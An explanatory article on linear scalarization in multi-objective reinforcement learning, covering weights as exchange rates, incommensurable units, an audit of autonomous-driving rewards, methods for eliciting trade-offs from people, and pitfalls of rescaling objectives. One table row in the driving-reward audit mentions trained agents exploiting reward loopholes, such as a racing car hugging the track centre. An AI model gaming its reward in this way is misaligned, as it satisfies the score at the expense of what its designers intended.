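# Linear scalarization and incommensurable units in multi-objective reinforcement learning

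## What it means to add objectives together

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results. After each action it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Textbook problems mostly have one thing to score, but practical problems tend to have several. A heating system should keep people warm and use little energy. A delivery robot should move quickly and avoid hitting people. Energy is measured in kilowatt-hours, warmth in degrees, speed in metres per second and collisions as a count. The usual way to combine such quantities into one reward is linear scalarization, which multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results.

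### Agents, policies and values

Suppose an agent controls the heater in a house. Every hour it observes the state, a description of the situation detailed enough to act on, which here consists of the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time of day. It then takes an action, such as running the heater at half power. The house warms or cools, depending partly on chance events such as a passing cloud or an open window, and the next hour begins in a new state. A policy is the rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action if the agent chooses at random. A deterministic policy always gives the same action in the same state.

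What counts is the reward over a whole run, or episode, and not just in the next hour. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Usually it is a discounted sum, in which a reward k steps later counts γ^k times as much as one that arrives now, with γ a number below 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 two steps later adds 8.1. Because of chance, one policy produces different returns on different days. Its value is the average return, with E standing for the average:

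V = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

Learning then means searching for the policy with the highest value. With a single reward, any two policies can be compared, because either one has a higher value or they tie.

Most algorithms use the Bellman equation to work out the value without waiting for the episode to end. It states that the value of a state equals, on average, the next reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) stresses that this works only because the return is a sum. Much of the appeal of weighted sums is that they preserve this additivity.

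### Several rewards at once

A vector reward has one number per objective, each in its own unit. For the heating controller, one hour might give a reward of (−1.5, −0.8) for using 1.5 kilowatt-hours of energy and causing 0.8 kelvin-hours of discomfort. (A kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfortable range for one hour.) Both numbers are negative because the agent maximizes reward and both quantities should be small. The return and the value are also vectors, since each component adds up separately.

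Policies can't always be ranked when their values are vectors. Miettinen (1994), in *On the Methodology of Multiobjective Optimization with Applications*, gives a short example: (1, 1) is less than (3, 3), but (1, 3) and (3, 1) can't be ranked from the numbers alone. A pair does have a clear winner when one policy Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that its value is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. In symbols, a value vector V dominates V′ when Vᵢ ≥ V′ᵢ for every objective i and Vᵢ > V′ᵢ for some i.

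A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, so any change that improves one objective worsens another. Miettinen recounts that Francis Edgeworth stated the idea in 1881 and Vilfredo Pareto developed it further in 1896. The Pareto front is the set of objective values that the Pareto-optimal policies achieve. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), which deals with language models, also describes the front as a set of objective vectors, while Roijers and colleagues use the term for the set of policies themselves. Every policy has exactly one value vector, so it is easy to convert between the two usages.

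Comparing policies by dominance eliminates the bad ones but doesn't determine which of the good ones to choose. Miettinen notes that all Pareto-optimal solutions are mathematically equally good, and that picking one takes information the objectives do not contain. That information has to come from a person or from a formula that represents that person's preferences.

### The weighted sum

The simplest such formula takes the value of each objective, V₁ to Vₙ, and a weight for each, w₁ to wₙ:

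V_w = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

Each weight determines how much one unit of its objective adds to the total. Roijers and colleagues require the weights to be positive and to sum to 1. The second condition only fixes the scale, because doubling every weight doubles every policy's score without changing how the policies rank. Their example is a mining company whose policies yield different amounts of several minerals. The weights are the prices per kilo (normalized to sum to 1), so the weighted sum is proportional to the market value of the minerals extracted. Adding the objectives is hard to object to in this case because a market has already set the weights.

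The formula above applies to whole returns, averaged over episodes, but an agent receives its rewards one step at a time. Weighting the rewards at each step gives the same total as weighting their sums at the end. Consider two hours of heating. The first uses 3 kWh and brings 1 kelvin-hour of discomfort, and the second uses 1 kWh and brings 2 kelvin-hours. Let the weights be 0.5 per kWh and 0.25 per kelvin-hour (they do not need to sum to 1). The hourly scores are −(1.5 + 0.25) = −1.75 and −(0.5 + 0.5) = −1, for a total of −2.75. Over the two hours together, the house used 4 kWh and had 3 kelvin-hours of discomfort, which also scores −(2 + 0.75) = −2.75.

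This is no accident of the numbers. Multiplying by a weight distributes over addition, and averaging respects both operations, so

w · E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ] = E[ (w · r₁) + γ(w · r₂) + γ²(w · r₃) + … ]

where each r is now a vector and w · r is short for its weighted sum. (All objectives must share the same γ.) The right-hand side is the value of an ordinary problem with a single reward. An engineer can therefore compute the weighted sum at every step, pass that one number to any standard algorithm, and get a policy that maximizes V_w. Everything known about single-reward problems carries over, including the theorem that some deterministic policy is always among the best.

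Nonlinear formulas generally lack this property. Roijers and colleagues show this with the Tchebycheff function, which penalizes a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, plus a small multiple (0.01 in their example) of the sum of all the weighted shortfalls. Suppose the ideal point is (3, 3), both weights are 0.5, and two undiscounted steps give rewards of (0, 3) and (3, 0). The total reward is (3, 3), which scores 0. If the steps are scored separately, each falls 3 short on one objective and scores −1.515, for a sum of −3.03. An agent that received the per-step scores as its reward would therefore optimize something other than what the designer intended.

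*Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out that if a linearly weighted problem is always equivalent to a problem with one reward, having several rewards adds nothing to what the agent can aim at. That is correct for an agent with fixed, known weights, but the separate rewards still matter to the people around it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that runs into a vase and breaks it. If an engineer asks why the robot did not swerve, a summed score shows only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate scores, the engineer learns that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by half a percentage point, and can then decide whether the estimate or the weighting was wrong.

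### Why the sum is everywhere

Linear scalarization is popular mostly because it is convenient. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists compatibility with standard algorithms as its first advantage, then reviews a series of recent methods and finds a weighted sum at the core of each, including some whose descriptions suggest something quite different. Hayes and colleagues also observe that most research either assumes a single objective or treats a simple linear combination as good enough.

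Building control, the source of the running example, is typical. *SINERGYM* (2024) describes a software testbed for training agents to run heating and cooling systems. By default, its reward adds two penalties, one for power consumption in watts and one for degrees outside a comfort range. Power has weight ω, comfort has weight 1 − ω, and each penalty has its own scaling constant. The newer benchmark *Building2Building* (2026) also sums two penalties but measures discomfort differently. It penalizes the squared gap between actual and target temperature, averaged over the building's zones, and adds a weighted penalty for energy use per square metre.

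Engineers often choose the weights by trial and error. Hayes and colleagues describe the common routine for a case such as a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. An engineer assigns a large penalty to floods, a reward to power output and a penalty to each step in which farmers go short of water. The engineer then trains an agent, looks at what it does, changes the numbers and trains again until the behavior seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this process semi-blind because the engineer sees only the policies produced by the numbers tried, and may miss a much better one.

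### Averaging first or combining first

Suppose a formula u turns a vector return G into one number. When returns are random, the designer must choose whether to average before or after applying u, a choice that does not arise in single-reward problems. Averaging each objective over many episodes and then applying u gives u(E[G]), the utility of the average, which the literature calls scalarized expected returns (SER). Applying u to each episode's return and then averaging the results gives E[u(G)], the average utility, called expected scalarized returns (ESR).

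Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a commuter. If the employer is relaxed about starting times, early days make up for late ones and only the average matters, so SER is the right criterion. If the employer fines every late arrival, each day matters separately, so ESR is the right one. In an invented example, the commuter arrives ten minutes early on half of all days and ten minutes late on the other half, and u is −1 for each minute late and 0 for arriving early or on time. The average arrival is exactly on time, so the SER score is 0. The ESR score is the average of 0 and −10, which is −5.

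If u also gives one point per minute of earliness, it becomes linear, and SER and ESR both give 0. They always match when u is linear, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A designer who uses a linear sum therefore never has to choose between them, but for the same reason, a linear sum cannot express the strict employer's view, in which ten minutes early does not cancel ten minutes late.

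When the formula is not linear, the choice between SER and ESR can lead to quite different policies. According to Hayes and colleagues, SER is more common in multi-objective reinforcement learning and ESR is more common in game theory. ESR also causes trouble for many learning algorithms, because the value of another minute or kilowatt-hour can depend on how much has already accumulated in the episode, and the usual Bellman equation does not account for that. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that ESR covers only averages of some function of the outcome. The variance of returns from day to day, for example, is not an average of that kind.

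### Two senses of "incommensurable"

Quantities in different units, such as seconds and joules, cannot be added directly. *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (2024), a work on robot planning, objects on these grounds that a weighted sum of objectives in different units is in general mathematically ad hoc. It also mentions a possible fix, which is to give the weights units as well. A weight in "per second" times a time in seconds is a pure number, as is a weight in "per joule" times an energy in joules, and pure numbers can be added. Choosing these weights requires someone to know the relative importance of the objectives well enough to put numbers on it.

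The word "incommensurable" can mean two things. In the weaker sense, two quantities are incommensurable if they lack a common unit of measurement. Kilowatt-hours and kelvin-hours are incommensurable in this sense, but kilowatt-hours and joules are not, since a kilowatt-hour is always 3.6 million joules. Objectives without a common unit can still have a sensible exchange rate, meaning the ratio of two weights that gives how much of one objective is worth one unit of the other. Shops, for example, price milk by the litre and cloth by the metre. Sharing a unit also doesn't determine the exchange rate. The mining company measures all its minerals in kilos and still needs a price for each.

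In the stronger sense, which is closer to what philosophers mean, two objectives are incommensurable if no exchange rate between them is correct. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, reserves the term for values that no single scale with a unit can measure, and reports several philosophers' argument that without such a unit there is no rate of substitution. One option can still be better than another even if nobody can say by how much, so Chang keeps "incomparable" as a separate word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, instead applies "incommensurable" only where neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Giving the weights units completely solves the weaker problem but doesn't address the stronger one, whose existence is disputed.

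### A heating controller with three policies

Suppose an engineer can choose from exactly three deterministic policies for one house in winter. Each episode lasts one day, rewards are not discounted, and the figures, all invented, are averages over many days.

| Policy | Energy per day (kWh) | Discomfort per day (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 40 |
| Medium | 10 | 25 |
| High | 20 | 2 |

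Low barely heats the house, and its 40 kelvin-hours of discomfort are equivalent to the house being about 1.7 degrees too cold for 24 hours. High's discomfort is equivalent to only one degree for two hours. Both columns are quantities to minimize, so we negate them to get the value vectors (−2, −40) for Low, (−10, −25) for Medium and (−20, −2) for High.

Medium uses 8 kWh more than Low and removes 15 kelvin-hours of discomfort. High uses another 10 kWh and removes another 23 kelvin-hours. Each step up improves comfort but uses more energy, so none of the three policies in the table dominates another. All three are therefore Pareto-optimal, including Medium, even though it never has the best weighted sum for any pair of weights. A fourth policy with 12 kWh and 30 kelvin-hours would not be Pareto-optimal, because Medium is better on both objectives.

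## Reading a weight as an exchange rate and asking people for it

To choose among the three heating policies, the engineer has to decide how much energy is worth using to avoid one kelvin-hour of discomfort. Suppose the answer is 0.3 kWh. The best policy is then the one with the lowest total of energy plus 0.3 times discomfort. That policy is Low, with a total of 2 + 0.3 × 40 = 14 kWh, compared with 17.5 kWh for Medium and 20.6 kWh for High.

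Then someone installs a thermometer that records in Fahrenheit. One kelvin is 1.8 Fahrenheit degrees, so every discomfort figure grows by that factor, but the program still multiplies discomfort by 0.3.

| Policy | Energy (kWh) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Cost | Discomfort (Fahrenheit-hours) | Cost, weight still 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 40 | 14 | 72 | 23.6 |
| Medium | 10 | 25 | 17.5 | 45 | 23.5 |
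| High | 20 | 2 | 20.6 | 3.6 | 21.1 |

High now wins and the house uses ten times as much energy, although the people living in it want exactly what they wanted before.

### A weight has units

The mistake was to treat 0.3 as a pure number. It is 0.3 kWh per kelvin-hour, which equals about 0.17 kWh per Fahrenheit-hour. Leaving the number at 0.3 raised the weight on comfort to 0.54 kWh per kelvin-hour. Low and High tie when 2 + 40w = 20 + 2w, which gives w ≈ 0.47, so switching thermometers moved the weight from below the tie to above it. Software that rescales objectives automatically can change an exchange rate in the same way.

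Energy also has a weight, which is 1, and only the ratio of the two weights matters. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) describe the weights for n objectives as an arrow in n-dimensional space and note that only its direction affects the ranking. A designer with n objectives therefore has to set n − 1 exchange rates.

Published rewards often make these rates hard to see. In the SINERGYM reward, equal weights on power and comfort don't necessarily balance the two, because the exchange rate is then the ratio of the two scaling constants, which could be anything.

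### Finding outcomes that tie

A designer can easily check an exchange rate without training an agent, by finding two outcomes that the reward function scores equally and asking people whether they find them equally good. At a weight of 0.3 kWh per kelvin-hour, using 3 kWh more scores the same as spending ten hours one degree below the comfortable range. If electricity costs 30 cents per kWh, the weight implies that avoiding those ten hours is worth 90 cents. If residents would pay two euros to avoid them, the weight is too low.

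Collisions need a different question, because nobody chooses a certain crash. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, use a gamble instead. They consider a car that can stay parked, complete a trip, or crash halfway. Let G be the return for each. If the car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes, driving ties with staying parked when

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

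which rearranges to

p / (1 − p) = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)]

The top of the fraction is what a crash costs compared with staying parked, and the bottom is what a successful trip gains. Their ratio is the number of successful trips per crash at the tie, or indifference point. The crashed trip adds half a trip's distance, so

kilometres per collision = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

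One reward that Knox and colleagues examined, for crossing an intersection, gives +1 for reaching the other side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. They assume a crossing of 20 metres that takes 4 seconds, or 20 steps. A success then scores 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and a crash halfway scores −10 − 0.1 = −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second limit takes 100 steps and scores −1. Compared with waiting, a success gains 1.8 and a crash loses 9.1, so driving breaks even at about five successful crossings per crash, or one collision every 110 metres. Under this reward, a car that crashes every 120 metres scores higher than one that never sets off.

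The calculation shows that a penalty of 10 against a bonus of 1 is lenient, though it may have looked strict. With everything else fixed, a standard of 2,000 km per collision would require a penalty of about 180,000.

### An audit of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. They developed eight sanity checks for rewards. Failing any of the first four reveals an error, while failing any of the last four is a warning.

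| Check | Sign of trouble | Finding or example |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward includes hints about how to drive, which can change the best policy | 13 of 19 papers clearly include hints, such as a bonus for overtaking |
| Preference orderings | The reward ranks two trips the opposite way from people | 7 of 9 rewards score a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference points | The tie occurs at a crash rate people would not accept | All 9 rewards |
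| Learnable loopholes | Trained agents earn reward through bad behavior | A racing car that always stays near the centre of the track |
| Missing attributes | The reward omits an outcome people care about | Counting progress but ignoring passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts one outcome twice | Separate penalties for collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | The designer tunes the reward until the agent behaves well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
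| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the time step | 9 of 10 papers |

The crash comparisons exclude the tenth closely studied paper because a collision appeared impossible in its task. In seven of the other nine, the reward function has no indifference point, because even a trip that ends in a crash scores higher than staying parked. The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. Knox and colleagues assume that damage ranges from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car lowers the score by as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. Crashing 500 metres into a one-kilometre trip scores 501, and staying parked scores 0.

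The strictest of the nine rewards comes from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving among crowds. It ties at 1.02 km per collision. (The appendix prints −515.71 as the return for a crash, but its formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that yields 1.02 km.) Knox and colleagues compare this with US drivers aged 16 and 17, whose crash rate is the highest of any age group, and multiply that rate by 37 to allow for drunkenness. The result is still only about one crash per 2,000 km, so a car at LeTS-Drive's tie point would crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk teenager.

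These figures depend on assumptions about speed and trip length, and Knox and colleagues often had to assume a trip of one kilometre. Reasonable changes to these assumptions would not eliminate a gap that large. One of the seven rewards that favour crashing should be excused, because its task was a racing video game. All the rewards in the comparison date from 2017 to 2020, so the figures reflect research practice at that time.

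Small collision penalties can be defended on practical grounds. An untrained agent crashes constantly, so with a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Either approach separates what people want from what helps the agent learn. A single hand-tuned weight reflects both, so it is a poor guide to either.

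In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning in the Context of Autonomous Driving*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sort driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. The simplest safety term, a fixed penalty for any collision, is the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. They call such penalties difficult to interpret because their effect depends on the size of the other terms. They also list nine papers whose rewards leave out comfort, which sets its exchange rate to zero.

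### Putting a price on everything

Knox and colleagues suggest designers could avoid unexplained weights by expressing every outcome in money. The reward for a trip would be the expected change in net profit for everyone it affects, including people outside the car. Some of these prices already exist. US government agencies use a "value of statistical life" to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death, and the Department of Transportation set it at $11.6 million in 2020. At that price, cutting one person's risk of death by one in a million is worth $11.60. A slower route that achieves this is worthwhile if the delay costs the passenger less than $11.60.

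Money makes the exchange rates visible, but someone still has to find them. One method is to ask people what they would pay, but *Measuring value tradeoffs* (Baron, 2000) describes a serious problem with the answers. When Jones-Lee, Loomes and Philips asked people in 1995 what they would pay for car safety devices, the average offer was only 20% higher for a device that prevented 12 injuries per 100,000 people than for one that prevented 4. Baron illustrates this with payments of $120 and $100, which imply $1 million and $2.5 million per injury prevented, respectively. A designer who needs one number has no obvious reason to choose either, and the gap widens for smaller risks.

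A constant exchange rate can also be wrong even when it is right on average. Knox and colleagues compare a taxi service that always drops passengers halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before departure. A reward proportional to distance covered scores the two equally, but Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second. The first half of a journey may be worth nothing to a passenger who needs to reach a pharmacy, so a fixed value per kilometre misrepresents what that passenger wants.

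### Why "how important is safety?" has no usable answer

Asking people how important each objective is doesn't give an exchange rate, because their answers contain no amounts, even though it seems like an easier way to get weights. Most people will say that safety matters more than speed, but few drive at walking pace to be safer. Baron makes the same point about the claim that health is more important than money, which people make easily without considering how much health or money is at stake.

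Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for a loss on another, so stating one requires two quantities. An apartment example in Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives in Multiattribute Utility Measurement?*, shows that the weights needed to express a trade-off depend on the range of available options. Suppose a tenant values a $20 cut in rent exactly as much as living 10 miles closer to work, and an analyst scores each attribute from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best. If the $20 cut is worth 10 points on the rent scale and the 10 miles are worth 50 points on the distance scale, rent needs five times the weight of distance to make them equal. If the available apartments are all between 5 and 15 miles from work, however,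 the 10 miles cover the whole distance scale and are worth 100 points. Rent then needs ten times the weight of distance, even though the tenant's preferences are the same.

### Swing weighting step by step

Swing weighting builds the ranges into the question. In the heating example, energy runs from 20 kWh at worst to 2 at best, and discomfort from 40 kelvin-hours at worst to 2 at best. The procedure goes as follows:

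1. Ask the resident to imagine a house with the worst value of both, using 20 kWh a day and still suffering 40 kelvin-hours of discomfort.
2. Ask which they would rather improve from worst to best if they could improve only one. Suppose they choose energy. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points.
3. Ask how valuable the other swing is by comparison. Suppose they say that cutting discomfort from 40 to 2 is 60% as good, so it gets 60 points.
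4. Divide each score by its range. Energy gets 100 / 18 = 5.56 points per kWh and discomfort gets 60 / 38 = 1.58 points per kelvin-hour.
5. Divide the second result by the first to get the exchange rate, 0.28 kWh per kelvin-hour.

With this rate, Low wins. The resident can check the result by asking whether ten kelvin-hours are worth 2.8 kWh. Dividing by the range assumes that every kelvin-hour matters equally, as any linear weight does.

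The trade-off method uses a different question to get the same kind of answer. The resident adjusts the more valuable swing until it is worth as much as the other. For example, they might say that going from 20 kWh to 9.2 kWh would be just as good as removing 38 kelvin-hours of discomfort, which also gives 10.8 / 38 = 0.28 kWh per kelvin-hour.

Both methods rely on people taking the ranges into account. Suppose the questionnaire had described discomfort as ranging from 21 kelvin-hours to 2, half the previous range. A consistent resident would value that swing at 30 points. A resident who still answers 60 doubles the exchange rate to 0.57 kWh per kelvin-hour, which makes High win.

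### Do people adjust their weights?

Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt tested this with 24 psychology students, of whom 20 followed the instructions. The students weighted attributes of apartments and of sites for natural gas plants, then repeated the task after the range of one attribute had changed. Although told to take ranges into account, they failed to adjust their weights properly. In a second experiment with a simple choice of cars, the researchers doubled one range and asked directly whether the weights should change, and most subjects said no.

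Later studies measured how much people adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes, using an index of range sensitivity that equals 1 for full adjustment and 0 for none. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found too little adjustment with both methods they tried. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, lists their results as 0.17 to 0.75, with a mean of 0.34.

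The wording of the question makes a large difference. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods of eliciting weights. In a task about job offers, starting salaries ran from $25,000 to $35,000, and holidays ran either from 10 to 20 days or from 5 to 25. The second holiday range is twice as wide, so the weight of holidays relative to salary should double. By Monat's account, the index of range sensitivity was 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 with swing weighting and between 0.63 and 0.78 with trade-off questions. Trade-off questions have their own bias, since they gave the most important attribute more weight than the other methods did.

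Monat shows how insensitivity to range can lead to a bad decision. A buyer compares three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100, and gives price a weight of 0.7 and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Scoring each attribute from 0 to 10 across the available cars turns a $200 price difference into the full ten points. The cheapest car wins with 7 points, although the most expensive one beats it on everything else. Properly adjusting the weights for the narrow price range would cut the weight of price to 0.18, and the most expensive car would win.

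Monat concludes that analysts should stop asking people to adjust their weights to the range of available options. In Monat's view, people hold fairly stable ideas of importance, so each scale should run from the worst to the best value they can imagine, whatever options are available. A television buyer might set 0 at $6,000 and 10 at $4,000 and keep those ends for every purchase. Fixed scales prevent weights from becoming outdated when the options change, but a buyer who picks different ends still needs different weights. Fischer preferred swing and trade-off questions because they came closer to the theory.

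Asking about specific amounts has a further advantage in reinforcement learning. The range of achievable outcomes is usually unknown until someone has trained some policies, and training them with a weighted sum already requires weights. People can answer a question such as "how much energy would you use to avoid ten kelvin-hours of discomfort?" without knowing the range.

Even then, the answers can depend on irrelevant details. Baron asked 53 people about buying a CD player for around $100 or a television for around $300. When they said how much they would pay to avoid an hour's travel for the CD player, the typical answer implied that an hour was worth about $16. When they said how long they would travel to save $20, the typical answer implied about $40. For the television, the figures were $29 and $76. The hour is the same length in each case, so a designer who asked only one of these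 questions would get a precise but largely accidental exchange rate. Baron's remedy is to show people the contradictions in their answers and let them resolve these themselves. In earlier work on health, Baron and colleagues found that people did not seriously object to this, and that different methods agreed better afterwards.

### Learning weights from comparisons

A designer can show people two outcomes and ask which is better, instead of asking them for numbers. Suppose a resident's exchange rate lies between 0 and 1 kWh per kelvin-hour. The designer asks whether they would rather use 5 kWh more or put up with 10 kelvin-hours of discomfort. If they choose to use the energy, the rate is at least 0.5, and the next question can test 0.75. Ten such answers narrow the range to about 0.001.

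Shi and Knox extend this idea to many objectives. If a person prefers a trip with outcome vector x to one with outcome vector y, the weight vector w must satisfy w · (x − y) ≥ 0. This inequality rules out all weights on one side of a plane. Their method constructs pairs of trips so that each answer removes a large part of the remaining region. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where κ = nR/ε, n is the number of objectives, R is the size of the initial region, and ε is the desired precision.

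Because every question splits the remaining region, no answer can contradict the earlier ones. Shi and Knox present this consistency as an advantage, but it also hides mistakes. If the resident misreads one question, the method discards the part of the region that contains the true weights, and no later contradiction will reveal the error. Shi and Knox prove their bounds assuming reliable answers and report no experiment with people, whose answers are often inconsistent, on Baron's evidence.

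Most work on learning from preferences allows for mistakes by using the Bradley–Terry model. If u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of two outcomes, the probability that a person chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

Two options with equal utility are each chosen with probability one half, and a larger difference makes the person more likely to choose the one with higher utility. In the heating example, let u be −k times the cost computed at an exchange rate of 0.3 kWh per kelvin-hour. Low's cost is 6.6 lower than High's, so the resident picks Low 66% of the time with k = 0.1 and almost always with k = 1. Fitting the model to many answers therefore estimates both k, which measures how consistent the person is, and the exchange rate, which is the only one of the two that affects which policy is best.

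Some methods that learn from comparisons do not reveal an exchange rate. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) attach a weight vector to each comparison and ask a person which of two stretches of behavior is better under those weights. The agent learns to score the separate objectives, but someone must still choose the weights it will use. People must also apply abstract weights to make each comparison, and they tend to misinterpret such weights when ranges change.

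Every method of asking people for weights depends on how accurate their answers are. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for checking a reward against a stakeholder's preferences and warns that the metric can mislead if the stated preferences do not reflect what the stakeholder believes. Knox and colleagues recommend running their sanity checks on learned rewards as well. For a learned driving reward, one would calculate the kilometres per collision it implies before trusting it.

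### Allowing people to say "incomparable"

A person who compares two trips can prefer the first, prefer the second, call them equally good or call them incomparable. The usual methods treat the last answer, a refusal to choose, as noise and discard it. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) treats it as information that the objectives conflict. Whether it also means that no correct exchange rate exists is a separate dispute.

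The model gives each answer a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The score for preferring the first trip is half the sum of its advantages on all objectives, and the score for "incomparable" rises with the spread of those advantages. If the first trip is better by 3 units on both speed and safety, the sum is 6 and the spread is 0, which favours a clear preference. If it is 3 better on speed and 3 worse on safety, the sum is 0 and the spread is large, which favours "incomparable". The sum weights all objectives equally, so the units the model learns for each objective still implicitly set an exchange rate.

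Drago and colleagues prove that the model can learn to predict a person's answers if those answers follow the model's assumptions and utility is a linear function of known features. Their bound on the prediction error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons. This holds if the fitting procedure finds the best possible fit. "Incomparable" answers can make the procedure stop at a worse fit, and the bound then includes an extra term that more data does not remove. For two objectives, they give a procedure that avoids this problem.

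Predicting the answers is easier than recovering the objectives behind them. Enough varied comparisons fully determine the sum of the utilities, but not the separate objectives, because the answers don't determine the scale of the conflict between them. With two objectives, the data also don't determine which is which. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers.

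This ambiguity limits how an agent can use the learned objectives. Even if the model predicts people's answers perfectly, only the policy that is best for the equal-weight sum is guaranteed to be right for any number of objectives. With two objectives, every policy that is best under some weighting of the learned objectives is also best under some weighting of the true ones, though the weights may differ. With three, policies from weightings far from equal may be only approximately Pareto-optimal. Such comparisons are therefore more reliable for learning one overall ranking than for learning each objective separately and choosing the weights later.

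## Rescaling objectives before adding them

Asking people for exchange rates takes time, so engineers often have software rescale the objectives to a similar size before weighting them. Once energy and discomfort both run from 0 to 1, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 still imply an exchange rate in kWh per kelvin-hour, even though they look like direct statements of how much each objective matters. That rate now depends partly on how the software rescaled the objectives.

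### The divisor is part of the weight

Most rescaling methods subtract one number, a, from an objective's value and divide the result by another, b:

V′ᵢ = (Vᵢ − aᵢ) / bᵢ

The weighted sum then becomes

w₁V′₁ + … + wₙV′ₙ = (w₁/b₁)V₁ + … + (wₙ/bₙ)Vₙ − constant

The constant is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on which one wins. (That holds for whole returns. Subtracting a constant from the reward at every step can change behavior if the agent is able to make episodes longer or shorter.) What remains is an ordinary weighted sum with weights wᵢ/bᵢ. For the heating controller, avoiding one kelvin-hour of discomfort is worth

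(w_discomfort / w_energy) × (b_energy / b_discomfort) kWh

The methods below differ mainly in where the divisors come from.

### Fixed reference ranges

The most transparent method is to choose the divisors before training and keep them fixed. An engineer might decide that 20 kWh a day is a lot of energy for this house and 40 kelvin-hours is a lot of discomfort, and divide by those. Weights of 0.55 on energy and 0.45 on discomfort then give an exchange rate of (0.45 / 0.55) × (20 / 40) = 0.41 kWh per kelvin-hour. Low ranks first at that rate, and because the divisors are fixed, adding a fourth policy can't change how the first three rank.

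Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, used a fixed range when they trained a simulated humanoid to run. The speed reward was min(h/10, 1), where h is the speed in metres per second. It rises by 0.1 for each extra metre per second and stays at 1 for speeds above 10 metres per second.

Divisors can also come from a reference policy. *MORAL* (2022) trains one policy for each reward, then divides that reward by the size of the return the policy earns. This would work badly for penalties that can get close to zero. In the heating example, training on energy alone would give Low, at 2 kWh, and training on comfort alone would give High, at 2 kelvin-hours. Both divisors are 2, so equal weights give a rate of 1 kWh per kelvin-hour, about twice the rate at which Low and High tie. The division matters less in MORAL itself, because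 the method then learns its weights from people's preferences. It divides the rewards to stop a single answer from ruling out too many weights at once.

### Min-max scaling and the policy nobody would pick

When nobody knows a sensible range in advance, software can take one from the results so far. Min-max scaling uses the lowest and highest values observed:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Suppose the engineer applies this to energy use and discomfort, with weights of 0.55 on energy and 0.45 on discomfort. Lower is better for both, so the policy with the lowest total is best. Low uses the least energy and causes the most discomfort of the three policies, so its total is 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.45. High does the reverse, so its total is 0.55. Now suppose training also produced a fourth policy, Wasteful, which heats the house with the windows open.

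| Policy | Energy (kWh) | Discomfort (kelvin-hours) | Total, three policies | Total, four policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 40 | 0.450 | 0.398 |
| Medium | 10 | 25 | 0.517 | 0.398 |
| High | 20 | 2 | 0.550 | 0.354 |
| Wasteful | 30 | 45 | – | 1.000 |

High now wins because adding Wasteful reverses the ranking of Low and High, even though nobody would pick Wasteful, which is worse than each of the others on both objectives. Wasteful widens the energy range from 18 to 28 kWh but the discomfort range only from 38 to 43 kelvin-hours, so a kWh loses more of its value than a kelvin-hour does. The exchange rate therefore rises from 0.39 to 0.53 kWh per kelvin-hour, passing 0.47, the rate at which Low and High tie.

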